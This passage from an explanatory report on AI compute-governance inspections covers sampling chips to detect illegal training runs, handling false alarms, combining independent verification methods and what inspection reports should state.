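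The estimate of K should leave out the original sample. Inspectors take a follow-up sample only when the original contains a hit, so including the original would push the estimate upwards. They will also want to read the chips next to the one that produced the hit, because those chips probably worked on the same run. This is a good way to collect more evidence, but the neighboring chips can't be used to estimate K because they were not chosen at random.

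Even a precise K does not prove that the run passed the threshold. Assuming full speed is cautious when planning a sample, but inspectors accusing an operator have to allow for chips that ran below full speed. Over 90 days, 1,540 to 3,560 chips could do 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would do 0.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25, so the run could have been legal. Recomputation can reduce the total that counts even further. In the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a third of the chips' arithmetic did not count toward the declared total. The 24 chips could also have worked on several small runs instead of one large one.

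Inspectors can clear an operator more easily with a follow-up sample. If only 3 of the 2,000 chips have unexplained snapshots, the upper limit for the whole data center is about 880 such chips. Even at full speed with 16-bit numbers, these could do no more than 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors can also use the sample to detect a false transcript. If the operator claims that the run used 300 chips, inspectors should find about 3 of them among the 2,000. Finding 24 would be practically impossible unless other unexplained runs were under way.

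### False alarms

Some reads of innocent chips will look suspicious. A scratch may resemble tampering, or hardware noise may make an honest transcript fail its check. Baker and colleagues attribute some of this noise to rounding, which varies slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers. Random memory errors are a much rarer cause. The studies they cite found at most about 30 such errors per billion hours of operation, which would affect about one chip in 15,000 over 90 days.

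Nobody can know the overall rate of false alarms before inspections begin. If it were one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 465 reads would be

1 − 0.999^465 = 37%.

An uninvestigated alarm is weak evidence of a large training run. If inspectors had put the chance of such a run at 10% beforehand, learning that the sample contained at least one alarm would raise it only to 22%.

One response is to re-examine every alarm and count it as a hit only if the second examination confirms it. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which assesses whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a tapeworm, assumes that follow-up tests eliminate all false positives. In an honest facility, inspectors would have to re-examine about one chip every two rounds of 465 reads. If the second examination clears 99% of innocent chips, the chance of a false accusation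 falls from 37% to about 0.5% per round. The second examination has to use a different method, since repeating the same test will often repeat the same mistake. It may also wrongly dismiss some real hits, and if it dismisses 5% of them, inspectors need 489 reads instead of 465.

The other response is to tolerate a certain number of alarms. With 465 reads, ignoring a single alarm reduces the chance of detecting the run from 95% to 80%, because the sample often contains just one of the run's chips. To get back to 95%, inspectors need a sample large enough that a run produces at least two hits 95% of the time:

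(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 5%.

The first term is the chance of no hits and the second is the chance of exactly one. With p = 0.643%, inspectors need 736 reads. Darby extends the calculation to any number of defects in the sample, and the table applies that extension to chips.

| Alarms tolerated | Reads for 95% detection | Chance that an honest operator exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 37% |
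| 1 | 736 | 17% |
| 2 | 977 | 8% |
| 3 | 1,204 | 3% |

Re-examination is clearly better than tolerating one alarm, which requires 271 extra reads in every round and still leaves a 17% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest operator. It also means ignoring a snapshot that could have led inspectors to the whole run. Tolerating an alarm makes sense only where a second examination is impossible.

Some alarms will remain ambiguous even after a second look. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses. Inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, for instance by temporarily sampling more chips. They can then request access that the agreement would not normally allow and, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off its clusters during the investigation. When findings at a nuclear facility are ambiguous, the IAEA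 often has the whole inventory retaken. Because this is slow and expensive, operators have a reason to keep good records.

Inspectors should keep a running count of alarms, including those they have excused. At one false alarm per 1,000 reads, an honest operator would have about two in a year of 1,890 reads. Six or more would occur in only about 1% of such years, so an operator with that many probably has faulty equipment or is hiding something.

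### Combining different kinds of evidence

If chip reads miss a run 5% of the time and a whistleblower program misses it 50% of the time, both miss it 2.5% of the time, provided they fail independently, meaning that when one method misses a run, the other is no more likely to miss it. Separate random draws meet this condition for misses due to chance.

A shared weakness breaks it. Suppose inspectors read chips and also check remote reports, each with a 5% miss probability, and both rely on the same snapshot firmware. Multiplying gives 0.25%. If there is a 10% chance that the operator has disabled the firmware's logging, the true figure is

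0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 10.2%.

If the prior chance of a run is 10%, two clean results then leave a 1.1% chance of a run instead of 0.03%. A whistleblower program doesn't depend on the firmware, so adding one that misses half of all runs would reduce the chance of missing a run from 10.2% to 5.1%.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent" and think human sources would make the technical layers harder to defeat, since the operator needs people to tamper with chips. But those people may not act independently. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had a separate 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If the operator involved only 20 people, that chance would fall to 18%, and it could be close to zero if the operator carefully vetted and monitored all 20.

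Inspectors also can't multiply the miss probabilities of methods that cover different ways of cheating. Suppose chip reads catch 95% of runs on listed chips, and searches for secret data centers catch 40% of runs on unlisted ones. An operator who knows this will use unlisted chips and escape 60% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

If two methods cover the same run but nobody knows how their misses are related, inspectors can safely use the smaller of the two miss probabilities for the pair. The two methods can't both miss the run more often than the better one misses it.

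### What an inspection report must state

A report that gives only "95% confidence" can't be checked, because 46 reads and 465 reads both give 95% for different runs. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of the sheep disease scrapie, names three things that determine confidence in a clean result: the sample size, the prevalence that the survey is meant to find, and the accuracy of the test. For chips, the report should contain:

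- **The list:** how many chips of each type were on it, on what date, and which chips were exempt or known to be missing.
- **The run:** the threshold, the longest run covered, the assumed speed and number format, and the resulting K. If only snapshots from after the threshold count as hits, the report should say so.
- **The sample:** how inspectors drew it, how many reads they planned and completed, and what happened to every chip that the operator could not produce.
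- **The read sensitivity:** the value used, the evidence for it, and how long the records last.
- **The alarms:** how many there were, how inspectors resolved each one, and the rule for counting hits, which they must set before the first read.
- **The result:** the number of hits and the detection probability, with the formula used. Any claim about the chance that a run took place also needs its prior.
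- **Shared failures:** anything that could defeat every read at once, such as compromised firmware, and whether the detection probability allows for it.
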